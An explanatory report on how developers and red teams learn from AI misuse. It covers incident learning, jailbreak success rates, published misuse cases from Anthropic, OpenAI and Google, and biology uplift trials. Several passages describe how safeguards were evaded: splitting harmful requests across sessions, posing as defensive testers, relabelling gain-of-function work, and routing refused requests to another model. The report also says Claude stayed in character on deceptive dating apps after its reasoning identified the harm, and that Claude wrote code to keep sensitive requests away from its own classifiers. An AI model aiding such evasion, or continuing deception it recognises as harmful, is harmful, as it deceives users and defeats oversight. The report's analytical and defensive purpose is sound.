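# Learning to defend against misuse of AI from incidents and red-teaming

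## What misuse, near misses and red-teaming are

People misuse an AI system when they use it to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, reports that scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well-documented forms of misuse, but that systematic data on how common they are remain scarce. AI companies also say that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in hacking. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

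Defenders learn about misuse from attempts that somebody caught and from red-teaming, in which people or programs are authorised to act as attackers to find weaknesses. The central question is whether defenders can learn enough from early attempts and tests in time to prevent worse attacks.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) favour an "observe and mitigate" strategy for many risks, in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for trouble, and tighten protection where it appears. For severe harm, meaning an event that would significantly harm humanity, they call for precaution instead of waiting. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Much misuse falls between a scam email and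 a catastrophe, and it is an open question how far the lessons of small cases apply there.

### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In misuse, the user intends it, while in misalignment, the AI system knowingly (in a broad sense of the word) causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake involves no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such cases accidents. The same outcome can fall into any of these categories. An AI payment agent that sends money to the wrong account may have misread a number, followed a fraudster's orders or acted against its instructions, and each cause needs a different fix. The categories can also overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious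 person.

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. A near miss could have led to harm but did not, either because a defence worked or by luck. Usage varies, and legal definitions vary further. The public AI Incident Database counts alleged near-harm as well as harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the database's size in March 2026 as 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents. Industrial safety researchers often use "incident" for both accidents and near misses.

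The terms "uplift" and "dual-use" also help in judging how much an attempt matters. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats the first page of a web search provides little uplift. Dual-use knowledge or tools serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a health official and someone planning an attack might use the same words to ask about weak points in a country's defences against epidemics.

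### Learning in five steps

Industries with major hazards have studied for decades how organisations learn from things that go wrong. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, divides the process into reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring its effect. Other models it reviews include sharing the results. Adapted to AI misuse, the process has five steps: notice an event, explain it, change a defence, share the lesson, and check that the change works.

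In a hypothetical case, a fraudster asks a chatbot for help posing as a bank's security staff. The chatbot refuses the direct request, so the fraudster splits the work into smaller requests that each look like ordinary correspondence. The fraudster sends the messages and one customer starts a transfer, but a bank clerk, uneasy about the customer's hurry, stops it.

Even noticing a near miss is difficult, because no single organisation has all the information. The bank has a record of the stopped transfer but can't tell that a chatbot was involved, and the chatbot's developer has the conversations but no sign of a victim. The clerk may not file a report, because the customer lost nothing. ESReDA lists common reasons for not reporting, including fear of blame, doubt about which events count, and the feeling that reports disappear into a "black hole". Automated monitoring only partly makes up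 for missing reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, so it is only a rough guide to misuse. The same paper finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that AI deployments should build such systems and treat near misses as data about the health of the whole deployment, with a set routine for turning them into new tests and policies.

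Suppose the bank does complain and the developer finds the account. An investigator could stop at the direct cause, that a fraudster used the product, but it is more useful to ask why no alarm went off. In this case, no alarm went off because the developer's software checked each request separately and never checked them together. Investigators of attacks also need to find out who is behind an attempt, how they work and what the result was. Gathering and sharing this information is called threat intelligence.

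The choice of fix depends on how the incident is explained. Banning the account stops one fraudster only until they open another. Software that examines related requests together addresses the method, but it is more expensive and may block the bank's own staff when they draft real warnings to customers. Organisations tend to pass over expensive repairs like this. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) found that in the Dutch companies it examined, planned actions got lost among many others, and companies favoured short-term fixes over work on underlying causes for reasons of time and money.

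Even a good repair protects only the developer that makes it. If other developers never hear of the scam, the fraudster can move to a less protected system. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own approach. Banks also need to learn from the scam, but their lesson is different. The clerk's suspicion was the defence that worked, and other clerks could learn what prompted it.

The last step is to check the new software. The developer can confirm that it is running, which is easy, or find out whether it stops this kind of scam, including versions that the fraudster has altered. A fall in detected scams does not prove that the software works, because the number would also fall if the fraudsters had learned to avoid detection.

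Drupsteen and colleagues tried to measure how much gets lost along the way. They surveyed 303 safety professionals in seven Dutch sectors about a similar process with four stages. Some 65% thought that their organisation investigated events well in practice, 60% that it planned well, 51% that it carried out its plans well and 38% that it evaluated the results well. The researchers multiplied these shares:

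0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08

They concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn. The exact number deserves little weight because it rests on opinions, and multiplying the estimates for each stage assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. If the same organisations did well throughout, as many as 38% would complete the whole chain. The weak points are more informative. Respondents most often named evaluation (20%) and reporting (19%), the two ends of the process, as the main bottleneck. The researchers also studied three companies closely and found no case in which anyone had evaluated whether an action prevented later incidents. ESReDA likewise distinguishes between analysing incidents and learning from them.

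### Safeguards and the attack success rate

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Some safeguards are built into the model. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), and often also train it on examples of successful attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training). They can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training (unlearning), though unlearning remains unreliable.

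Developers also use safeguards outside the model. A classifier is a separate model that screens requests, answers or internal signals and flags or blocks prohibited content. Classifiers work well against much misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Developers can also monitor users over time and ban accounts. Under trusted access, they give sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Because each measure has gaps, developers combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues stress that much of this protection fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

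A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, though the threshold for "many" varies between studies. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited help, so 30 successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 3%. Even when the rate is low, an attacker who keeps trying can be likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is one reason to combine refusals with account bans, which limit the number of attempts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described success rates as falling but still relatively high.

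### From war games to language models

Red-teaming takes its name from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) instead dates the practice to the 1960s and follows its later spread to computer and airport security.

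In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified computer systems. In practice, red-teaming overlaps with penetration testing, another computer security method, in which experts look for ways into a system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes the two on the grounds that a red team models a particular adversary and maps weaknesses from that adversary's point of view.

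*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI and raised the question of how to get organisations to apply the lessons. Chat interfaces that appeared in late 2022 let anyone attack a model in ordinary language. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describes the grassroots movement that followed, in which people of many backgrounds invented new methods. Within a year of the interfaces' appearance, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, an executive order by US President Joe Biden made red-teaming part of proposed federal oversight of AI.

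Doubts about red-teaming grew as the practice spread. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports the fear that it amounts to "security theater", a show of safety that hides reckless releases. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming is only a performance unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the weaknesses and verifies the fixes. Of the five steps, a red team helps with noticing and explaining, and other people have to do the rest.

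Some teams also test too few parts of a system, whereas real attackers go for the weakest part, whether that is the AI or the ordinary software around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of red-teaming in computer security. None of the computer-security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported an attack on the software around the model or the preparatory stage before an exercise.

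### Why attackers are harder to learn from than accidents

When a worn part nearly causes a crash, an engineer can replace it and inspect similar parts, which will not change their behaviour in response. Near misses are valuable in such settings because, as Drupsteen and colleagues explain, they have much the same causes as accidents, and only the defences and recovery determine which of the two occurs. Where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce the risk drastically.

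Once a classifier blocks one way of asking a model for help, a fraudster can rephrase the request, open a new account, switch to another developer or download an open-weight model. A record of past attacks therefore predicts future ones less well than a record of worn parts predicts breakdowns, and the defender's own fixes help make the record out of date. The record also overrepresents careless attackers, because they are easier to catch than careful ones.

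AI makes the contest harder still because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which new attacks and new training follow each other. One crowdsourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Sinha and colleagues write that many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw. They advise defenders to treat each jailbreak as one instance of a class of weakness, and to make attacks harder when they cannot make them impossible. Security engineers already do this for some permanent flaws in processors and in the internet's routing system.

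The contrast with accidents has limits. Attackers have budgets and habits, and a fix that adds a month to their work is worth having. The causes of accidents also change. ESReDA describes how organisations under cost pressure drift towards the edge of safe operation. Defenders can also try to anticipate how an attacker will react. Shah and colleagues give red teams advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. They concede that such tests measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

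One concern about learning from misuse attempts and red-team tests is that both can cause harm. An attempt may hurt its victim before defenders learn anything from it. A test can damage systems or people outside the test, which is why red teams work under agreed limits. It can also distress the testers, who may spend their days producing and reading harmful material. Publishing a finding can help the next attacker, which is an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Computer security's usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. Sinha and colleagues suggest that when nobody yet knows how to fix a weakness, the wait before publication may have to be longer and involve more parties.

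## How developers turn detected misuse into safeguards

AI developers have records of the conversations in which people plan misuse and sometimes carry it out, evidence that banks and police forces rarely have. Several developers employ threat intelligence teams to study these records. In a typical case, an automated system flags an account and investigators work out what its owner is doing. The company then bans the account and any linked accounts it can find, adjusts its classifiers, and warns other companies, the authorities and sometimes the public.

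### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its service. Its investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude for espionage. They labelled the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group").

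*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says some of the break-ins succeeded, which makes the campaign an incident rather than a near miss.

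Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The operators ran Claude through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model execute commands on a computer, and connected it to open-source security testing software. The model could then look for weaknesses, break in, move through a network, collect data and choose its next step based on the results. People picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. To get past Claude's refusal training, they posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. The pretext was hard to detect because a hired tester and a spy take many of the same technical steps.

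The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the work and doesn't reflect how much each task mattered. One human decision about whom to attack can matter more than many automated scans. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also updated its detection systems to recognise the pattern and added new classifiers. The notices gave victims a chance to secure their networks, and the updated detection could hinder other groups that try the same kind of attack with Claude.

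Later cases show why a developer needs investigators as well as classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 of these people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and nothing in any single conversation revealed the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

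In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and has since launched classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. By the time of the ban, however, the group had built its own simulation software, which works without Claude.

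Shared warnings can also go out of date quickly. A Russian espionage group in the same report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild it until they no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around conventional detection faster than defenders can update it. A list of known malicious files is of little use against such a group, but a description of how the group works may stay useful for longer.

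### A study of 832 banned accounts

A single campaign can be unusual, so *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts were not a random sample, because the researchers kept only those banned in that period that had enough detail to classify.

For each account, the researchers summarised the activity and matched the methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains and many security teams use. The catalogue sorts techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 broader goals called tactics. They recorded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

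Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered.

#### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact was. Traditional formulas in computer security multiply threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack needs all three to succeed, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero.

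The researchers chose addition because they wanted to know which accounts most deserved a defender's attention, even when one part of the score was missing. The example below uses invented numbers. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and all parts have equal weight, which may not be true of Anthropic's formula.

| Illustrative account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied (out of 100) | Added and averaged (out of 100) |
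|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes working malware, no known victim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Minor misuse with minor effects | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

With multiplication, the malware author ranks below the minor offender only because nobody has found a victim yet. Addition reverses the order, so an investigator would look at the malware author first, perhaps in time to prevent an attack.

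The score does not measure the chance of a successful attack. A beginner who accidentally creates a dangerous program can score high without any bad intent. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it matters when the scores are used to measure how misuse is changing.

#### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations. They point out that users increasingly asked for help with tasks inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts within the network became 8.9% more common, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%.

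The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. To illustrate how large that effect could be, suppose that 100 riskier and 100 less risky accounts misuse a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 25 of the riskier accounts and 50 of the less risky ones, so riskier accounts make up 33% of those caught (25 of 75). In the second half, after improving its detection of serious attacks, it catches 64 of the riskier accounts and again 50 of the less risky ones. The riskier share of accounts caught rises to 56% (64 of 114), although misuse has not changed.

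Nothing suggests that detection explains the whole rise in the real data, but the published percentages cannot rule it out. The shift towards work inside networks doesn't rule it out either, because better detection of riskier accounts would produce the same shift. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to them during the year could have changed the scores. Both percentages describe the mix of banned accounts, not the number of attackers.

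#### Breadth is a weak guide to risk

Among the 832 accounts, the number of techniques used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores, although security teams often treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker. Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score so that they weren't comparing it partly with itself.

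An account's risk score depended more on what the attacker asked for than on how many techniques they used. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude link the steps of an attack and act on the results. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for that kind of automation, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend it.

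These correlations hold among accounts that Anthropic had already caught. They do not measure how well breadth would separate attackers from the far larger number of ordinary users, which is the harder task for an automated system.

Anthropic changed several defences in response to this and other analyses. It updated its classifiers and expanded its probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal signals, to pick up the behaviour associated with high scores. It is also developing ways to detect long chains of automated actions. Its most capable models now block clearly prohibited requests, such as help with ransomware, in real time. For dual-use security work, the company set up the Cyber Verification Program, a form of trusted access that lets professional defenders keep using the models. The researchers give no figures on how much misuse each change has stopped.

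### Five biology cases

Biological research seldom produces clear evidence of intent, whereas in hacking cases a stolen database or a ransom demand often provides it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and it does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm.

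In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, these details together worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

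The investigators found an online platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developers knew classifiers were blocking their customers, and they had set up another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that hid the users' locations, and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected.

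The operator returned within days. The developers then added a test to keep sensitive requests from ever reaching Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described the test as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya project, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. After such a change, the original classifier would record fewer suspicious requests even though the research was continuing.

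In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early when it arises naturally, but it can also help someone create one. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of request, so the researcher used two older and weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers reduced the quality of the help but did not stop the project.

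In the third case, someone used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The project concerned the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to evade the immune system. The classifiers did not intervene because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. But a scientist who knows which genes weaken a virus when removed also knows which ones to preserve or strengthen. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, which made it hard to tell who was asking.

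The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms and a system for designing new ones. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the identity of some agents vague in progress reports. The classifiers allowed most of this work by design. Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these researchers were trained scientists working on new molecules.

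Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it is not available. The location rule allowed the company to act without deciding what the research was for, but it would not have applied to a scientist doing identical work in a permitted country.

#### Why Anthropic turned to trusted access

If a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme send the same text, a strict classifier will block both and a lenient one will allow both. Better training can reduce misreading of requests, but it can't supply facts about the sender that the request doesn't contain. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access, with classifiers still restricting the most dangerous material. It also wants to retain enough data to detect misuse, because some users in these cases reached Claude through services that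 keep no record of conversations.

In the last three cases, the text alone did not settle the user's purpose, which supports the first half of this argument well. The cases give less support to the idea that checks on users would settle it. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and a check of name and employer might have confirmed that. Scientists also may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive work, so even an honest answer about its purpose would have been misleading.

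Trusted access also makes the accounts of approved users more valuable to thieves. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that stole access keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attempt suggests that a company running trusted access has to monitor how people use approved accounts as well as screen who applies for them.

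A rule that blocks users by institution would also shut out many legitimate researchers along with the few who cause concern. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### How OpenAI and Google report misuse

OpenAI and Google publish similar reports, but they look at different kinds of misuse from different positions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, concerns two covert attempts to influence public opinion, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes both. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre aimed at Latin America, and they hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The other operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists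 and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen media outlets.

OpenAI rated the Russian and Iranian operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The Russian operation reached Category 5, the second-highest level and the highest OpenAI had ever reported, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, the Iranian operation's articles reached Category 4, but its social media comments reached only Category 2. The Breakout Scale is better suited to judging actual damage than Anthropic's risk score because it measures what has already happened outside the company's service. Anthropic's score is better suited to early warning because it can be high before anyone suffers harm.

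Chat logs can reveal what attackers are trying to do, but judging the damage requires outside evidence because attackers exaggerate their success to their superiors. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their own success, and OpenAI could not corroborate all of the claims in them. In some cases, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

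Google can often see the victim's side as well, because its threat intelligence group works with Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for clients. Google's September report drew on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Google's own Gemini models and activity in criminal communities, according to *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (Financial Express, 2026).

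Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, shows the advantage of this wider view. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), analysts found a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held stolen data and a system of AI agents that turned newly published security fixes into working attacks and launched them. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of weaknesses with no human involved. The system used models from several developers and others that ran on the attacker's own equipment. Each developer would have seen only part of the operation in its logs, and none could have cut off the attacker's access to the locally run models.

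In May 2026, Google also reported finding a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw before the group could use it on a large scale. Google believes the group developed the exploit with AI. The company says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, which is appropriately cautious because nobody can confirm that the attack would otherwise have happened.

The three companies respond to misuse in much the same way. Google uses classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans to limit misuse of Gemini. According to SecurityBrief US, Google said in its September report that it had fed lessons from several campaigns back into its models' safety systems. OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian accounts and informed the authorities.

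Developers differ more on how much AI has changed misuse. OpenAI thinks the methods in its October cases largely resembled those of influence operations before generative AI, although the operators worked faster and wrote more fluently. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had similarly concluded that most of the people OpenAI caught were adding AI to existing ways of working. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, but not necessarily using new methods. Anthropic instead stresses that individuals can now run campaigns that until recently needed a skilled team.

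These views are compatible. Defenders face a serious change when many more people can use an old method, even if a specialist would find nothing new in any single attack. This also affects which defence is most worth funding. If attackers mostly exploit known weaknesses faster, then repairing ordinary software quickly may prevent more harm than adding another classifier, but AI developers have little control over those repairs.

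Attackers often use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes how they may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies.

### How far to trust the reports

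A company can report only the misuse that it detects, mostly on its own services, so its reports omit careful attackers and most people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable and heavily guarded models. Perhaps the safeguards worked, or attackers chose easier models, or some attacks went unnoticed. The reports do not contain enough information to tell these explanations apart.

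Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts its October cases involved. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but not of how common it is.

The choice of cases can also serve a company's interests. In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese campaigns that criticised American data centres and spread false claims about the security of ChatGPT users' data. It found no evidence that the campaigns had spread meaningfully beyond their own activity, but a report on them casts some criticism of its industry as foreign propaganda. Anthropic's September report lists hacking and weapons work alongside distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that the copies lack Claude's safeguards, which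 is a fair safety concern, but distillation also threatens its business. Google sells security products, and it presented a new one in response to the attacks in its November report. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a reason to look for confirmation from people who have nothing to gain.

Critics of the 2025 report on GTG-1002 objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that security firms normally share, such as the internet addresses and malicious files the attackers used. Without them, other defenders could not search their own systems for the same group, and nobody outside Anthropic could test the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes technical traces for several cases, which meets part of the objection, though the report is not a direct reply to the critics.

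One of those cases has some outside support. Microsoft had published its own account in July 2026 of attackers using hotel wi-fi to steal data and deliver malware, a method Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware with AI. Microsoft's account draws on different evidence and supports Anthropic's description of the attack, but it can't confirm how much Claude contributed, because only Anthropic has the group's conversations with Claude.

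Governments named in the reports tend to reject them outright. After OpenAI's June report, the Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research but firmly opposed "groundless attacks" on China (HNGN, *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says*, 2026). The embassy did not address the evidence. OpenAI's claims about who was responsible were more limited than the headlines. It traced one campaign to people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients, and said it could not directly attribute the other.

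The biology cases are the hardest to check. Anthropic withheld the names because exposure could endanger scientists who may have done nothing wrong, and it withheld technical details that could help someone make a weapon. Both are good reasons, but outside biologists therefore cannot compare the company's account with the researchers' published work or judge for themselves whether the older models gave only clerical help. Anthropic's report also uses "uplift" in a different sense, to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, which is difficult to estimate for research that has not harmed anyone.

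## How red teams test safeguards and measure the results

A developer that waits for real attackers learns only from the ones it catches, so red teams look for weaknesses earlier. They test what a model could help an attacker do and how hard it is to get that help past the safeguards. A model may be easy to jailbreak but offer little dangerous help, or be able to speed up a weapons programme but be very hard to jailbreak. Testers therefore usually measure the two separately, removing safeguards to test the model's abilities and leaving them on to test its defences.

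### Measuring uplift

Researchers answer the first question with uplift trials. They recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, randomly assign them to two groups, and give both groups the same harmless stand-in for the real task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in results probably comes from the model and not from talent or motivation.

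Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They tested whether AI models help novices with the practical work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is common in research. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques. One group of 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 participants had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

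Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). The trial showed no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the observed completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

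Partial progress gives a little more information. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had any effect from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

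Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biology tasks done at a desk. The effect may have been smaller in the laboratory because the work there depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

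Bad advice from the models was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models were often wrong and the novices were poorly equipped to notice. The trial's result may become outdated, because the accuracy of the models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026, and a better model could remove this obstacle even if its users were no more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. They also tested only novices, so the trial is a poor guide to what a model adds for trained scientists like those in Anthropic's biology cases.

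More recent trials have mostly been desk-based. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, for which researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams. They checked each person's coursework to find people who knew enough to attempt the task but weren't experts, and they tried to spread experience with AI models evenly across the groups. These checks determine what kind of attacker the results apply to.

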